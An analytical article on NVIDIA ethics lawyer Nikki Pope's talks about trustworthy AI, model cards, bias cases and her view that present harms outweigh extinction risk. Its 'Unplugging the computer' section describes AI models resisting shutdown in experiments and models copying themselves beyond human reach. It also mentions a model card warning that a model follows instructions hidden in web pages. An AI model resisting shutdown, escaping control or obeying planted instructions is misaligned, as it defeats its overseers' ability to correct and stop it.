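# Nikki Pope's interviews and talks on trustworthy AI

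## Who Nikki Pope is and where she has spoken

Nikki Pope is a lawyer who leads work on AI ethics at NVIDIA, the American company whose processors many developers use to train and run AI models. She joined in 2020, after a career in legal practice and academic research on algorithms in the criminal courts. Since 2021 she has spoken on podcasts, in the press and at conferences about what NVIDIA calls trustworthy AI, meaning AI development that prioritizes safety and transparency for the people who interact with it. NVIDIA's *Hear From Industry Visionaries That Were at GTC 2026*, a list of speakers at its developer conference, gives her most recent known title, senior director of AI and legal ethics.

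### From wrongful convictions to NVIDIA

Pope told Niki Christoff, host of the podcast Tech'ed Up, in *AI Mythbusting* that her interest in the subject began in about 2005, when she joined the advisory board of the Northern California Innocence Project, which works to exonerate wrongly convicted people. The board work led her to look at how courts and police use technology, and she left her law firm to become managing director of the High Tech Law Institute at Santa Clara University. She had been an attorney at the firm, Cooley LLP, for ten years, according to NVIDIA's staff biography, *Nikki Pope*.

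At Santa Clara, she studied predictive algorithms in bail and sentencing. A typical tool compares facts about an arrested person, such as age and earlier arrests, with the records of past defendants and scores the risk that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. A judge may see the score before deciding whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. If police have arrested one group more often than another for the same conduct, the records reflect that difference and the score can reproduce it. Pope told Christoff that the research was "very eye-opening" about problems with AI, particularly for women and minorities.

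Pope had already spent years with people who had been wrongfully convicted. In 2015 she co-authored *Pruno, Ramen, and a Side of Hope*, a book of stories about surviving wrongful conviction (pruno is alcohol that prisoners brew in their cells). She also co-founded The Pruno Fund, a nonprofit that helps exonerated people after their release. NVIDIA connects the fund to the ethics side of her job. Her history also shows in the cases she picks. When she talks of an "existential threat" from AI, her first example is a man whom police arrested after a faulty facial recognition match.

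Before law school she had been a manager in financial services, entertainment, consumer products and web businesses, and she has an MBA in marketing as well as her law degrees. (One NVIDIA biography gives her LLM, a postgraduate law degree, as privacy law and another as intellectual property. Nothing much hangs on it.)

The NVIDIA post was new when she took it. A partner from her old firm, by then at NVIDIA, called to ask whether she wanted to be head of AI and legal ethics. She said on Tech'ed Up that she had not known what that was but "had been trying to get into NVIDIA for years". She says the job covers the vendors NVIDIA works with, the models it releases, the data it trains them on and the uses it will refuse to support. One NVIDIA biography says she helps business units and product teams build the company's trustworthy AI principles into its models and systems. The other calls her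 an internal advisor to development teams, and neither mentions a power to stop a release.

### What NVIDIA sells, and how a language model works

Pope's own family had to ask what NVIDIA was. Before the AI boom, she said, people knew it as a maker of chips for video games. Those chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), do many simple calculations at the same time. Drawing a game scene and training a neural network both require this, which is how NVIDIA came to supply the AI industry.

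Chips are now only part of NVIDIA's business. Pope described the company to Christoff as a "full stack company" that can provide processors, software and finished models, some of them built for particular customers. NVIDIA also publishes its own family of open-source models, Nemotron, and devoted an episode of its podcast to them. Pope attributed the phrase "We are a platform company" to Jensen Huang, then the chief executive. NVIDIA announced that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive.

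NVIDIA's range of business matters when reading Pope because the company both makes AI models and sells equipment to others that make them. Any of these models may harm someone, so NVIDIA has money at stake in almost any rule about who must test an AI system, document it or pay for the harm it causes.

The systems she discusses most are chatbots, which run on language models. A developer trains a language model by having it predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the right token more probable. To produce text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, software picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. For example, a trained model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France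 is".

Pope gave podcast listeners a shorter version. She argued that a user who says "I was talking with ChatGPT" was not talking with it. The user typed a prompt, and the machine was "predicting what the next word would be" in a reply. "That's really all it's doing," she added. This fairly describes how the text is produced, but it omits much of how developers shape a model after the first round of training. They reward answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check, so the model no longer simply continues text in the way typical of the internet. Her description also doesn't settle her further claim that the machine is "not thinking". Predicting the next word of a correct legal argument or a working program may take a great deal of computation. Whether any of that counts as thought is a separate argument, which she did not make on the podcast.

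### Podcasts, interviews and panels

Pope discusses her views at length in two conversations from 2024, the Tech'ed Up episode and an interview with Techopedia, a technology news and reference site. The podcast's page has no date, but she says OpenAI introduced ChatGPT "a couple of years ago", which fits 2024 because ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The podcast transcript includes laughter, false starts and interruptions, so it is a good source for her exact words.

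The conference record is much thinner. Her earliest known panel was at GTC in November 2021, on how an organisation should choose its AI principles. Adversa AI's *Secure and Trusted AI presentations from NVIDIA GTC 2021* (2021), a roundup from an AI security company, describes a huge number of such principles, ranging from practical to merely aspirational and from very specific to general, and notes that a company eventually has to choose among them. It does not report which ones Pope would have picked. Also in November 2021, she was a guest on *Solving for Tech Ethics*, a podcast from the consultancy Deloitte. In January 2024 she joined a session that also carried Deloitte's name at CES, the consumer technology show in Las Vegas. CES's *Nikki Pope* lists it as a 40-minute slot on governing the risks of AI.

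Bob Sutor, an analyst who attended the March 2024 GTC panel on the ethics of generative AI online, described it in Futurum Group's *AI in Context* (2024). The panel covered bias, intellectual property, indemnification (a supplier's promise to cover a customer's legal losses), open-source models and the duties of developers. One suggestion was that developers should offer legislators technical options for reducing harm. Sutor thought the speakers implied that the people writing the rules don't always understand the technology. He disagreed, because in his experience they and their staff know the issues well. He doesn't say which panelist made the point, and he attributes nothing in the article to Pope by name, so none of it can be treated as her opinion.

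Black Hat's *Nikki Pope* (2024) places her among the speakers at that year's Black Hat USA, a computer security conference, in August.

Pope very probably spoke on a 2025 panel about how to balance regulation, safety and security as AI systems grow more powerful. NVIDIA's *Navigating Critical Challenges in AI Governance* (2025) gives the speakers' job titles without their names, and one of them is "Sr. Director, AI and Legal Ethics", which was her title in both 2024 and 2026.

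Pope's 2026 appearances are better documented. In March she discussed regulation at GTC with William Dunning of the law firm Simmons & Simmons. *AI regulations are already out of date* (2026), a press report, paraphrases several of her remarks about enforcement and lawsuits. The article also covers a second GTC panel with different named speakers and attributes some points only to "panelists", so readers need to be careful about which views they attribute to her.

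| Date | Event | Format | Other speakers | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | GTC, "Developing Trustworthy AI Principles" | Panel | Ricardo Chavarriaga, Cathy Cobey, Will Griffin, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Short abstract, from Adversa AI |
| November 2021 | Deloitte, *Solving for Tech Ethics* | Podcast | Not known | Podcast episode |
| 9 January 2024 | CES, "Harnessing AI Innovation While Governing Risk" | Deloitte session | Not known | Listing and biography, from CES |
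| 18 March 2024 | GTC, "Beyond the Output: Navigating the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI" | Panel | Iain Cunningham (NVIDIA), Brian Green (Santa Clara University), Gina Moape (Mozilla Foundation) | Attendee's report, from Futurum Group, which points to a replay |
| 3–8 August 2024 | Black Hat USA | Conference session, title not known | Not known | Speaker biography, from Black Hat |
| 2024 | Techopedia | Press interview | None | Published interview |
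| 2024 | Tech'ed Up, "AI Mythbusting" | Podcast | Niki Christoff (host) | Full transcript, from Tech'ed Up |
| March 2025 | GTC, "Navigating Critical Challenges in AI Governance" | Panel (her part inferred) | Three NVIDIA colleagues | Abstract and video page, from NVIDIA |
| March 2026 | GTC, "AI in the Age of Regulation: Build Trust Through Compliance" | Panel | William Dunning (Simmons & Simmons) | Press report with paraphrased remarks |

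The table leaves out one later listing. NVIDIA's *Learn From the Builders Shaping AI's Future*, a page for the GTC in Berlin on 20–22 October 2026, includes Pope, but the names around hers appear in the same order as in the list for the spring conference, so NVIDIA may have reused that list.

### The NVIDIA AI Podcast

Pope has no known episode of the *NVIDIA AI Podcast*, the company's own interview show. Her name does not appear in the listings for episodes 125 to 148 or 153 to 301, but she could still appear in episodes 149 to 152 or any after 301. A short clip of her is also possible in a compilation such as episode 282, a look back at 2025, whose description names no one.

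NVIDIA employees appeared on the show more than a dozen times between episodes 255 and 301, to talk about chips, climate simulation, robots and, in one case, the safety of self-driving cars. But when the show covered responsible AI in October 2023, the guest was Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University. Her arguments in that episode aren't evidence of Pope's views.

### How far to trust the record

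The sources agree on the basic facts of Pope's career, but the Black Hat biography matches NVIDIA's almost word for word, so it isn't independent confirmation. Pope's own account on Tech'ed Up is consistent with both, and there is little reason to doubt it.

Pope has given her opinions in friendlier settings than one would like. NVIDIA organised all the GTC panels. Deloitte, which hosted her 2021 podcast appearance and put its name to the CES session, is a business partner of NVIDIA. Futurum Group discloses that it does or has done paid work for many technology companies. Christoff, who says she works a lot with founders and chief executives, had discussed the main points with Pope beforehand, invited her to repeat them, and agreed with nearly all of them. When Pope said she could not see how AI could threaten humanity if people can just unplug the computer, Christoff moved on to the next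 myth. She also never asked how NVIDIA's sales might influence the company's view of risk. The transcript is therefore good evidence of what Pope thinks, though it shows little about how well her views stand up to questioning.

The material is also spoken, and so sometimes imprecise. Pope says that an AI tool made her a slide presentation in about a minute and saved an hour of work, but later in the same conversation she says it took three minutes and saved half an hour. She also names five languages but counts them as six. These slips are harmless, but they are a reason to check her figures and case histories against another source before relying on them.

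Pope is in-house counsel at NVIDIA, which means her employer is her client. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, so if she has ever advised against a product and been overruled, she is not free to say so on a podcast. A careless public remark about who is to blame for an AI failure could also be used against NVIDIA in a lawsuit. Her silence about disputes inside the company is therefore not evidence that there were none. Her position also makes her remarks somewhat more credible when they are unfavourable to the industry, such as her forecast at GTC in 2026 that AI companies will keep facing product liability suits over alleged harm to people.

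## What she means by trustworthy AI and ethics by design

NVIDIA defines trustworthy AI as an approach to development that prioritizes safety and transparency for the people who interact with a system. Pope expanded on this definition in *What Is Trustworthy AI?*, an early 2024 NVIDIA article. Developers who follow the approach accept that no model is perfect. They test for safety, security and unwanted bias, and they tell customers and the public what a model is for and where it fails. NVIDIA groups this work under four principles: privacy, safety and security, transparency, and nondiscrimination.

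### The four principles

To protect privacy, Pope wants developers to consider where their data came from. If a model learns from people's faces, voices, artwork or health records, they should check whether those people gave appropriate consent. She recommends federated learning for hospitals and banks. For example, each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own patients' records and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. A central server combines the changes, returns the improved model and starts another round. The records never leave the hospital, though an attacker can sometimes reconstruct parts of them from the changes.

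Safety and security cover both accidents and attacks. NVIDIA's main product for this is NeMo Guardrails, software that developers place between a language model and its users. A bank could use it to keep a chatbot on the subject of banking, restrict the language and data sources in its answers, and block malicious use when the chatbot connects to other programs. Pope also points to NVIDIA chips that protect data from intruders while a program uses it.

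For transparency, NVIDIA publishes model cards, which describe a model's intended use, training data, performance and limits. Pope also mentions retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant passages and gives them to the language model with the question, so that the model can cite them in its answer. Citations help a reader check an answer, but they don't explain why the model produced it. The current wording of the transparency principle, in NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI*, sets a higher standard: "Explain, in non-technical language, how an AI system arrived at its output." Researchers can do this only in part for large language models.

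Nondiscrimination means looking for signs that an algorithm treats some groups unfairly, then changing the data or the variables. One remedy in the article is synthetic data, which developers generate to fill gaps in real recordings. But the example is a self-driving car whose data includes too little extreme weather and too few accidents. Filling that gap makes the car safer, which is a different goal from preventing unfair treatment of groups.

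### Legal compliance and "responsible AI"

A company can obey the law and still fall short of these principles. Pope distinguishes data that is "legally available" from data that is "socially responsible to use", and wants developers to think about both. For example, it may be legal to post photographs of strangers at a demonstration, and in some countries for a company to train on them, but the strangers never agreed to help build a face recognition system. Pope gives no test for what is socially responsible and doesn't say who at a company decides or whether a decision not to use data is final, so the law is the only standard an outsider can enforce.

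She defined a related term, responsible AI, in Techopedia's *The Big Interview With Nikki Pope*. She said its goal is for companies to design and implement AI in ways that consider its impact on "individuals, communities, and society", which includes people who never use the system. A defendant waiting for a bail decision doesn't interact with the software that scores him, so on a strict reading the definition of trustworthy AI excludes him. Pope probably doesn't intend that, because her article also discusses effects on society, and she uses the two terms to mean mostly the same thing. Her definition of responsible AI is weaker in one respect, because a company can meet it by considering a harm and still release the product.

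### Ethics by design, step by step

"Ethics by design" means dealing with ethical risks while people are still planning and building a system. The phrase appears in *Foundations for Deploying Trustworthy AI*, NVIDIA's abstract for a March 2023 panel, but the abstract doesn't mention Pope. She doesn't use the phrase in either of her long 2024 interviews, though much of her advice there fits the idea.

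Voice cloning, one of Pope's examples, shows how the steps follow one another. The actor James Earl Jones agreed to license his voice to Disney so that it could keep using the voice for Darth Vader. Scammers use the same technique to imitate someone's grandson and ask for $5,000 because he is in jail. A company therefore has to decide first which uses it will support. Next it chooses its data, in this case recordings from people who consented. Its staff then check whether the system works worse for some accents and try to misuse it, for instance by cloning a voice without permission, a practice called red-teaming. They write up the results in a model card and add guardrails, such as a block on any voice without a record of consent, before they release the system. She would test riskier systems more, so one that recommends medical procedures would get more testing than one that recommends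 films.

The order matters because a bad test result before release can still send the team back to the data or make it drop the use altogether. After release, customers depend on the product and changes cost more. The work must still continue, since scammers will look for ways around the guardrails. A speaker in Canada's parliament described ethics by design as running from the first data collection to the monitoring of finished systems (openparliament.ca, 2022). In UC San Diego Today's *Creating AI That Helps Not Harms*, the philosopher David Danks similarly treats it as a myth that ethical issues arise only in initial development.

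### Model Card++

Outsiders can't watch most of these steps, but they can read the model card. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, as Pope recounts in NVIDIA's *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, a post last updated in October 2025. NVIDIA developed its extended version, Model Card++, in 2020. It adds the ++ Promise, a statement of how NVIDIA approaches model development, and four subcards on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security.

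The way the format was developed gives some idea of what an in-house ethics adviser does. Lawyers worked on it with engineers, researchers, and product and security staff, and they ran a pilot to find out which facts the engineers could supply consistently. A consultant on algorithmic bias helped them design a bias assessment that complied with privacy law. In an NVIDIA survey of developers, 90 percent thought model cards were important, and 70 percent would recommend the existing ones unchanged. They most wanted information on performance and licensing, followed by ethical considerations. The post doesn't give the sample size. Pope had earlier talked to Deloitte about her work in a podcast episode, which became a written interview in June 2022. Podchaser's *Multi-lens technology ethics with NVIDIA’s Nikki Pope* (2021) dates the episode to 8 November 2021 and gives its theme as AI ethics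 across industries, but doesn't report her answers.

A current example is the card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large language model that NVIDIA (2026) released on 4 June 2026. In the main card, NVIDIA names dozens of training datasets and acknowledges that some of the models it used to generate training text had produced political or nationalistic narratives, which it then filtered out. It also gives benchmark scores for coding, science questions, customer service and other tasks, but none for bias.

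In the bias subcard, NVIDIA names a test, BBQ, but again gives no score. BBQ consists of questions about people from different groups, and in the ambiguous ones the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, the text might mention that a man and a woman both applied for an engineering job, and the question might be which of them was bad at maths. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that keeps picking the woman is relying on a stereotype. Without the score, a bank or hospital can't know how often Nemotron does this. Elsewhere on the card, NVIDIA says it has tested for comparable outcomes across nine characteristics, including age, disability and religion. These match BBQ's nine categories, so the statement is probably based on that test alone. NVIDIA tested for bias only in English.

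Some entries are stranger. One field is for the characteristic with the greatest difference in performance, which should mean something like age or gender. NVIDIA's answer is that the model varies a lot at high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. In the field for the participation of adversely affected groups in design and testing, NVIDIA entered "None". It's hard to see how that entry meets the standard Pope set when she told Tech'ed Up that a technology company is "presumptuous" if it assumes it can solve the problems of a community its staff don't belong to.

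On privacy, NVIDIA says it complied with the law when it collected publicly available data and uses filters to help stop its models from reciting personal details. It does not mention consent, which Pope tells developers to check. The card is much more useful on security because it gives developers a clear reason to add guardrails. NVIDIA warns that the model is prone to follow malicious instructions, including ones hidden in web pages, and that without safeguards an attacker could run code on the user's system.

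### The CEO test

Pope's best-known example of bias comes from the early days of image generators. She told Tech'ed Up that she typed "American company CEO" into one and got four middle-aged white men. When she added "diverse", she got some men with blond hair and some with dark hair. She eventually got three white men and an Asian man, but never a woman or a Black person, whatever she typed.

One set of four men would prove little, because a generator that drew a woman a quarter of the time would produce no women in about 32 percent of its sets of four (0.75⁴). The story is persuasive because the generator failed even when she asked for variety, which makes the share of women among real CEOs irrelevant. She didn't name the generator or say how many times she tried.

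By 2024 the results were "much better". She said she would now get one woman in four, because 25 percent of American CEOs are women, and would get Black or Asian CEOs if she asked for them. Her 25 percent figure is plausible for American companies in general, but far too high for the big corporations that most people picture. Women ran about a tenth of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, in 2024. They were around 30 percent of chief executives in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, which also counts people who run small firms.

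It is also debatable whether a generator should copy the real proportions. Pope seems content with one woman in four because that matches the share of women in the job. But she also wants training data to represent "the community that's going to be using the model", and about half of that community is female. The real proportions are right for a news story on who runs American business, but a school designing a careers poster may reasonably want more women. No default suits both, so it matters more that the generator does what the user asks, which it failed to do in her example.

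She offers two remedies, which are to train on representative data or to add guardrails afterwards. Better data changes what the model learns, but the company has to find suitable pictures and pay for more training. A guardrail is quicker to add. For example, software can add words such as "woman" to some prompts before the model receives them. But such a rule can produce the wrong picture when historical accuracy or the user's request requires specific details. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024 after it depicted German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian.

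### Seven thousand languages

Pope calls language a passion project. The world has about 7,000 languages, and she argues that AI serves the speakers of most of them badly or not at all. She imagines a Swahili speaker with a pregnancy problem visiting a clinic where an AI system recommends treatment. Converting English to Swahili with a dictionary won't work, Pope says, because it would miss slang and local words that may be essential to the diagnosis. She has relatives in Cajun country and in the Gullah Geechee communities of South Carolina, and she can't understand half of what they say even though they speak English.

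Her argument applies less to modern translation software than to a dictionary, because the software uses the context of whole sentences. It also works far better with Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers, than with a language that has little writing online. Her argument is stronger for those smaller languages and for speech. If the software gets a spoken word wrong, it may translate the wrong word fluently, and neither doctor nor patient may notice.

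NVIDIA's own practice is some way from what she recommends. Nemotron 3 Ultra supports ten languages, not including Swahili. In the later stages of training, NVIDIA used 8.6 million English examples, about 62 times the 138,000 it used for each of the other nine languages. It also made 132,067 multilingual safety examples by running existing safety data through a translation model. Using a translation model is better than using a dictionary, but it's close to the shortcut she warns against.

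She would rather see communities build their own systems, as Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, did with its speech recognition software. By her account, the station already had the community's trust and won the support of its elders. People told stories and read articles aloud for the dataset. The station now licenses the software, and the revenue goes back to the community. "That's what democratization of AI means to me," she said.

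Her account holds up on the main points. NVIDIA describes the system as bilingual in Māori and New Zealand English, and as "built and owned by its own language community". In 2018 Te Hiku ran a ten-day campaign in which about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech. It controls access to the recordings under a licence that requires users to pass benefits back to the Māori people. The licence is based on kaitiakitanga, the Māori principle of guardianship. NVIDIA has an interest in the story, since Te Hiku belongs to its startup programme and trained the model with NVIDIA chips and software. This also means the community still relies on a foreign supplier to use the data it owns.

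Few communities have a radio station to start from, as Te Hiku did. Pope acknowledged to Techopedia that building a model is expensive and takes skilled developers, and said the industry must not let the cost widen the gap between those who have technology and those who don't. She didn't say who should pay. Te Hiku's software also does less than the clinic she imagined would need, because transcribing what a patient says is only the first step in a diagnosis.

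### What documents and suppliers can control

A basic weakness of model cards is that developers write them about their own products. In May 2026 NVIDIA published tests of a tool that reads a model's files and drafts a Model Card++, usually in about a minute. The tool filled in 91 percent of the fields, and 76 percent of its answers were correct. When NVIDIA removed the documentation and left only the code, completion fell to 61 percent and accuracy to 28 percent, though it scored accuracy more strictly in the second test. Much of what belongs on a card, such as whom the developers consulted, isn't in the code, so somebody has to record it first. "Correct" here means that an answer matches the developer's own documentation, so a false claim copied from that documentation would still count as correct.

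*英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes Model Risk Bench, which NVIDIA announced on 1 December 2026. Companies can use it to test models for cybersecurity, bias and data protection risks before deploying them. Nemotron 4 Super is due in early 2027. If its model card includes Model Risk Bench scores, buyers will have numbers, whereas the Nemotron 3 Ultra card only names a test.

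A model card doesn't control what a customer does next. Thousands of enterprises develop AI on NVIDIA's GPUs, according to NVIDIA, and many of their models have nothing to do with Pope's team. Even with Nemotron, NVIDIA can only advise developers not to bypass the guardrails unless they add similar ones, and developers can ignore that advice once they have downloaded the model. NVIDIA can still refuse to support a use, and it has expanded its national security and export control programmes to strengthen oversight of how its technology is "sold, deployed and accessed worldwide". Its oversight can evidently continue after a sale, although tracking chips is easier than tracking how a customer's model affects mortgage applicants.

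## Her argument that the existential threat is harm happening now

When people in the AI field speak of an existential threat, they usually mean that AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Pope uses the phrase for harm that wrecks the life of a person, a family or a community today. She made her case twice in 2024, briefly to Techopedia and at more length on Tech'ed Up. It runs roughly as follows:

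1. Whether a threat is existential is "dependent upon where you are and who you are", so a danger to one family's existence counts.
2. AI already wrecks some people's lives.
3. AI cannot end humanity, because people can unplug the computer.
4. People should therefore work on the harm that is happening now.

Pope's argument combines a claim about a word, two claims about facts and a claim about priorities, and any of them could be right while the others are wrong. Her new definition of "existential threat" does little to support her priorities. If the term covers both a wrongful arrest and human extinction, a regulator still has to decide which to work on. But her priorities don't need the definition. If AI can't end humanity, present harms come first whatever anyone calls them. Someone who thinks AI could end humanity might still put present harms first, because police departments can fix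 bad arrest procedures now and nobody is sure how to control an AI system much more capable than people.

Pope told Techopedia that some in the industry use "existential threat" for the possibility that humans lose control of AI and "risk annihilation", and that people who deal with biased AI would call the bias "the real existential threat". She also applied the term to communities that lack the benefits of AI, either because they can't get access or because the data leaves them out. Missing out on a useful technology can be a serious disadvantage, but calling it existential stretches the term, since most kinds of poverty would then count too.

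### The arrest in Detroit

Pope's main example is a man in Detroit, whom she doesn't name. Police arrested him in front of his wife and children after a face recognition error. She says he went to jail, developed stress problems, had a heart attack and lost his job. She is almost certainly describing the arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020, but some of the other details don't match his case.

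The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), from Williams's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union and a University of Michigan law clinic, describes how the error led to an arrest. In October 2018 a thief stole watches from a Shinola store. The security footage was dark, and the thief wore a hat and never looked at the camera. A face recognition search on a still from the footage returned an old driver's license photo of Williams as a possible match, but not his current one. A detective then showed the current photo and five others to a security consultant who had not been in the store and knew the thief only from the same footage. She picked Williams, and the detective requested a warrant without disclosing these weaknesses.

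The lineup was close to worthless as a check on the software's match. The software searches for faces that resemble the one in the picture, so whoever it returns will tend to look like the thief, guilty or not. A witness who has seen only that picture is likely to repeat the software's mistake, and a magistrate then sees what looks like two pieces of evidence. The city denied the lawsuit's allegations before it settled. But Wired's *How Wrongful Arrests Based on AI Derailed 3 Men's Lives* (2022) reports that James Craig, the police chief at the time of the arrest, had already apologized and blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

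Police held Williams for 30 hours. His daughters, aged five and two, had watched the arrest, and he was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. He kept going to work, though, and prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest. He told Wired he had since had several strokes, and wondered whether stress from the case or the deaths of two siblings had contributed. Neither account mentions a heart attack.

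The man who lost his job was someone else, Michael Oliver, whom police stopped on his drive to work in July 2019 and jailed for more than two days. He lost the job, painting car parts, because of the arrest and the court dates, according to his lawyers, Robinson, McNeal and Kuhn (2021), in *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint*. He then couldn't pay his rent, according to CBS News' *Wrongful arrest exposes racial bias in facial recognition technology*. The same detective handled both cases, and Pope seems to have combined the two men's stories. This hardly weakens her argument, since both men are real and Oliver's life was badly disrupted for a while.

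It matters more that she blamed "that technology" for threatening the family. The software did produce false leads, and such software misidentifies Black people more often than white people. But the lead report in Oliver's case carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. The victim, a teacher, had also told police that the thief was a former student, possibly called Terry, but according to Robinson, McNeal and Kuhn, the detective never looked for Terry.

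Detroit's remedy was therefore mostly a set of rules for police. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) explains that under the settlement, a face recognition lead plus a lineup identification is never enough for an arrest warrant. Detectives need independent evidence before they hold a lineup, and two supervisors must approve the warrant request. Witnesses see one photo at a time and state how confident they are. The city also paid Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). A federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

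The rules seem to have worked, at least in that police now rarely use the software. They ran 115 searches in 2020, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and only one of the nine produced a lead, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. The department also had to audit its warrants back to 2017. It told BridgeDetroit that it had finished, but didn't immediately supply the findings. The problem continues elsewhere. The ACLU counts at least 14 publicly known wrongful arrests across the country. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported that the ACLU sued in June 2026 on behalf of Richard Dillon, whom Florida police had arrested in 2023 although he told them he was more than 300 miles from the crime.

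### Kidney patients and single mothers

Pope told Techopedia that an AI that treats Black kidney patients worse than white ones potentially threatens their lives. She didn't name a system that does this. One well-documented harm to Black kidney patients in the United States came from a formula that a doctor could work out on a calculator, not from AI.

Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A common version of the formula also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A higher number means healthier kidneys, and patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their number falls below about 20. A Black patient whose result would have been 18 got 20.9 instead, and couldn't start building up waiting time until the disease was worse. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration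 Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, a study of Black patients, found that the median time to reach the threshold was 1.9 years shorter without the race term.

OPTN, which sets American transplant rules, banned race-based versions of the kidney-function formula in June 2022. Since January 2023, its policy *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations* has let Black candidates recover the waiting time they lost. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*. The American Kidney Fund puts the gain at about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings among Black patients. But *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that only 109 of 274 eligible patients at one center got time back. Another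 104 lacked the necessary lab records, and nine had died.

The episode supports a narrower version of Pope's warning. If a developer trained a model on transplant records from before 2022, the model could learn to list Black patients late, because hospitals did. The model might also be harder to fix than the formula, because anyone could see the formula's race term and delete it, while a neural network usually has no single number that stands for race.

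Neither of these examples fully supports her argument that the existential threat is harm happening now. The Detroit arrests involved AI and did great damage, but nobody died. The kidney formula, which may well have caused deaths, wasn't AI.

Her mortgage example is hypothetical. Pope said that if a single mother applies for a loan, "maybe that AI will not treat you fairly" because of biased training data. That could happen, as it can with bail scores. Even if the developer removes marital status, the model may infer it from a single income and childcare costs. US law already forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status. Pope cited no actual case, so her example is not evidence that AI has already caused this harm.

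### The toaster and the next word

Pope's doubts about extinction start from her view of AI as a machine that people can adjust. She told Tech'ed Up listeners to think of it as a toaster and said that if it burns the toast, "you turn the dial" until you get the toast you want. She objects to saying that a language model "hallucinates", because she thinks only humans do that, and prefers to say that it creates incorrect information. She agreed with Christoff that describing AI in human terms makes it seem scarier and more sophisticated than it is.

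There are good reasons to accept this. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a knowledgeable friend may expect it to warn them when it is unsure, as a friend would, and may not check its answers. Describing AI in human terms also makes it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. In the Williams case, according to his lawyers, Detroit officers later admitted that "the computer got it wrong". It did, but that account leaves out the detective, who was responsible for ignoring a warning in capital letters. Pope did the same when she blamed the technology for what happened to the family.

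"Hallucination" is harder to replace. The word does suggest a mind that normally perceives the world, but "incorrect information" loses the useful distinction between an error a chatbot may repeat from its training data and one it may invent. Pope gave Techopedia an example of invention, a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual assault and cited a *Washington Post* article that doesn't exist. A reader can catch that kind of error by looking for the article. "Fabrication" would work as a name for it, though people fabricate things too. Pope herself talked on the podcast about people "who the AI doesn't understand", so she evidently also finds these terms hard to avoid.

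The comparison fails when it comes to what the machine can do. A toaster has one function and a dial with a predictable effect. Nobody sets a language model's billions of internal numbers by hand, and developers often learn what it can do only by testing it. A model produces text by predicting the next word, but this doesn't limit what it has to work out to choose that word. A chess program also picks one move at a time, yet it can beat the world champion.

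A mathematical proof is a good test because it is text and one wrong step can ruin it. In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours for each set of three problems. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs.

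Pope said in 2024, about much weaker systems, that AI can "only do what we asked" it to do. The Olympiad result fits that in one sense, since people set the problems, but nobody gave the model the steps of the proofs, and the problems were new, so it had no published answers to copy. This doesn't show that the model is conscious, and Pope may well be right that it isn't. But people who fear extinction worry about what a system can do, whether or not it is conscious.

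### Unplugging the computer

Pope said she never understands how AI could threaten humanity "if all you have to do is unplug the computer". In July 2026 Jensen Huang, her employer's chief executive, also dismissed the idea that AI will end humanity, calling it "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). He worried that overreaction could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive position, while Pope worries about the people AI harms now.

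She is right that a company can switch off a chatbot running on its own servers. The standard replies concern more capable systems that act on their own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so a robot that plans well enough has a reason to prevent that, even though it feels no fear and nobody gave it a wish to survive. The same is true of almost any other goal. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

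There may also be no single computer to unplug. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. NVIDIA offers its Nemotron models for download and has no way to recall the copies. If a thief stole a dangerous model, or the model copied itself, it could run on rented servers in several countries, and people would have to find them all to shut it down.

People may not want to use the off switch even when they know where it is. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on AI, turning it off will do immediate damage, so whoever is in charge will hesitate, particularly while experts disagree about the danger. Pope's own example counts against her here. Detroit could have stopped using face recognition at any time, but eight months after Williams's arrest, the city council renewed the software contract for two years, according to Wired.

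These replies don't show that extinction is likely. They depend on AI outwitting the people who watch over it, or on people letting it spread without safeguards, and developers and governments can work to prevent both. But an off switch doesn't rule out extinction, contrary to Pope's argument.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

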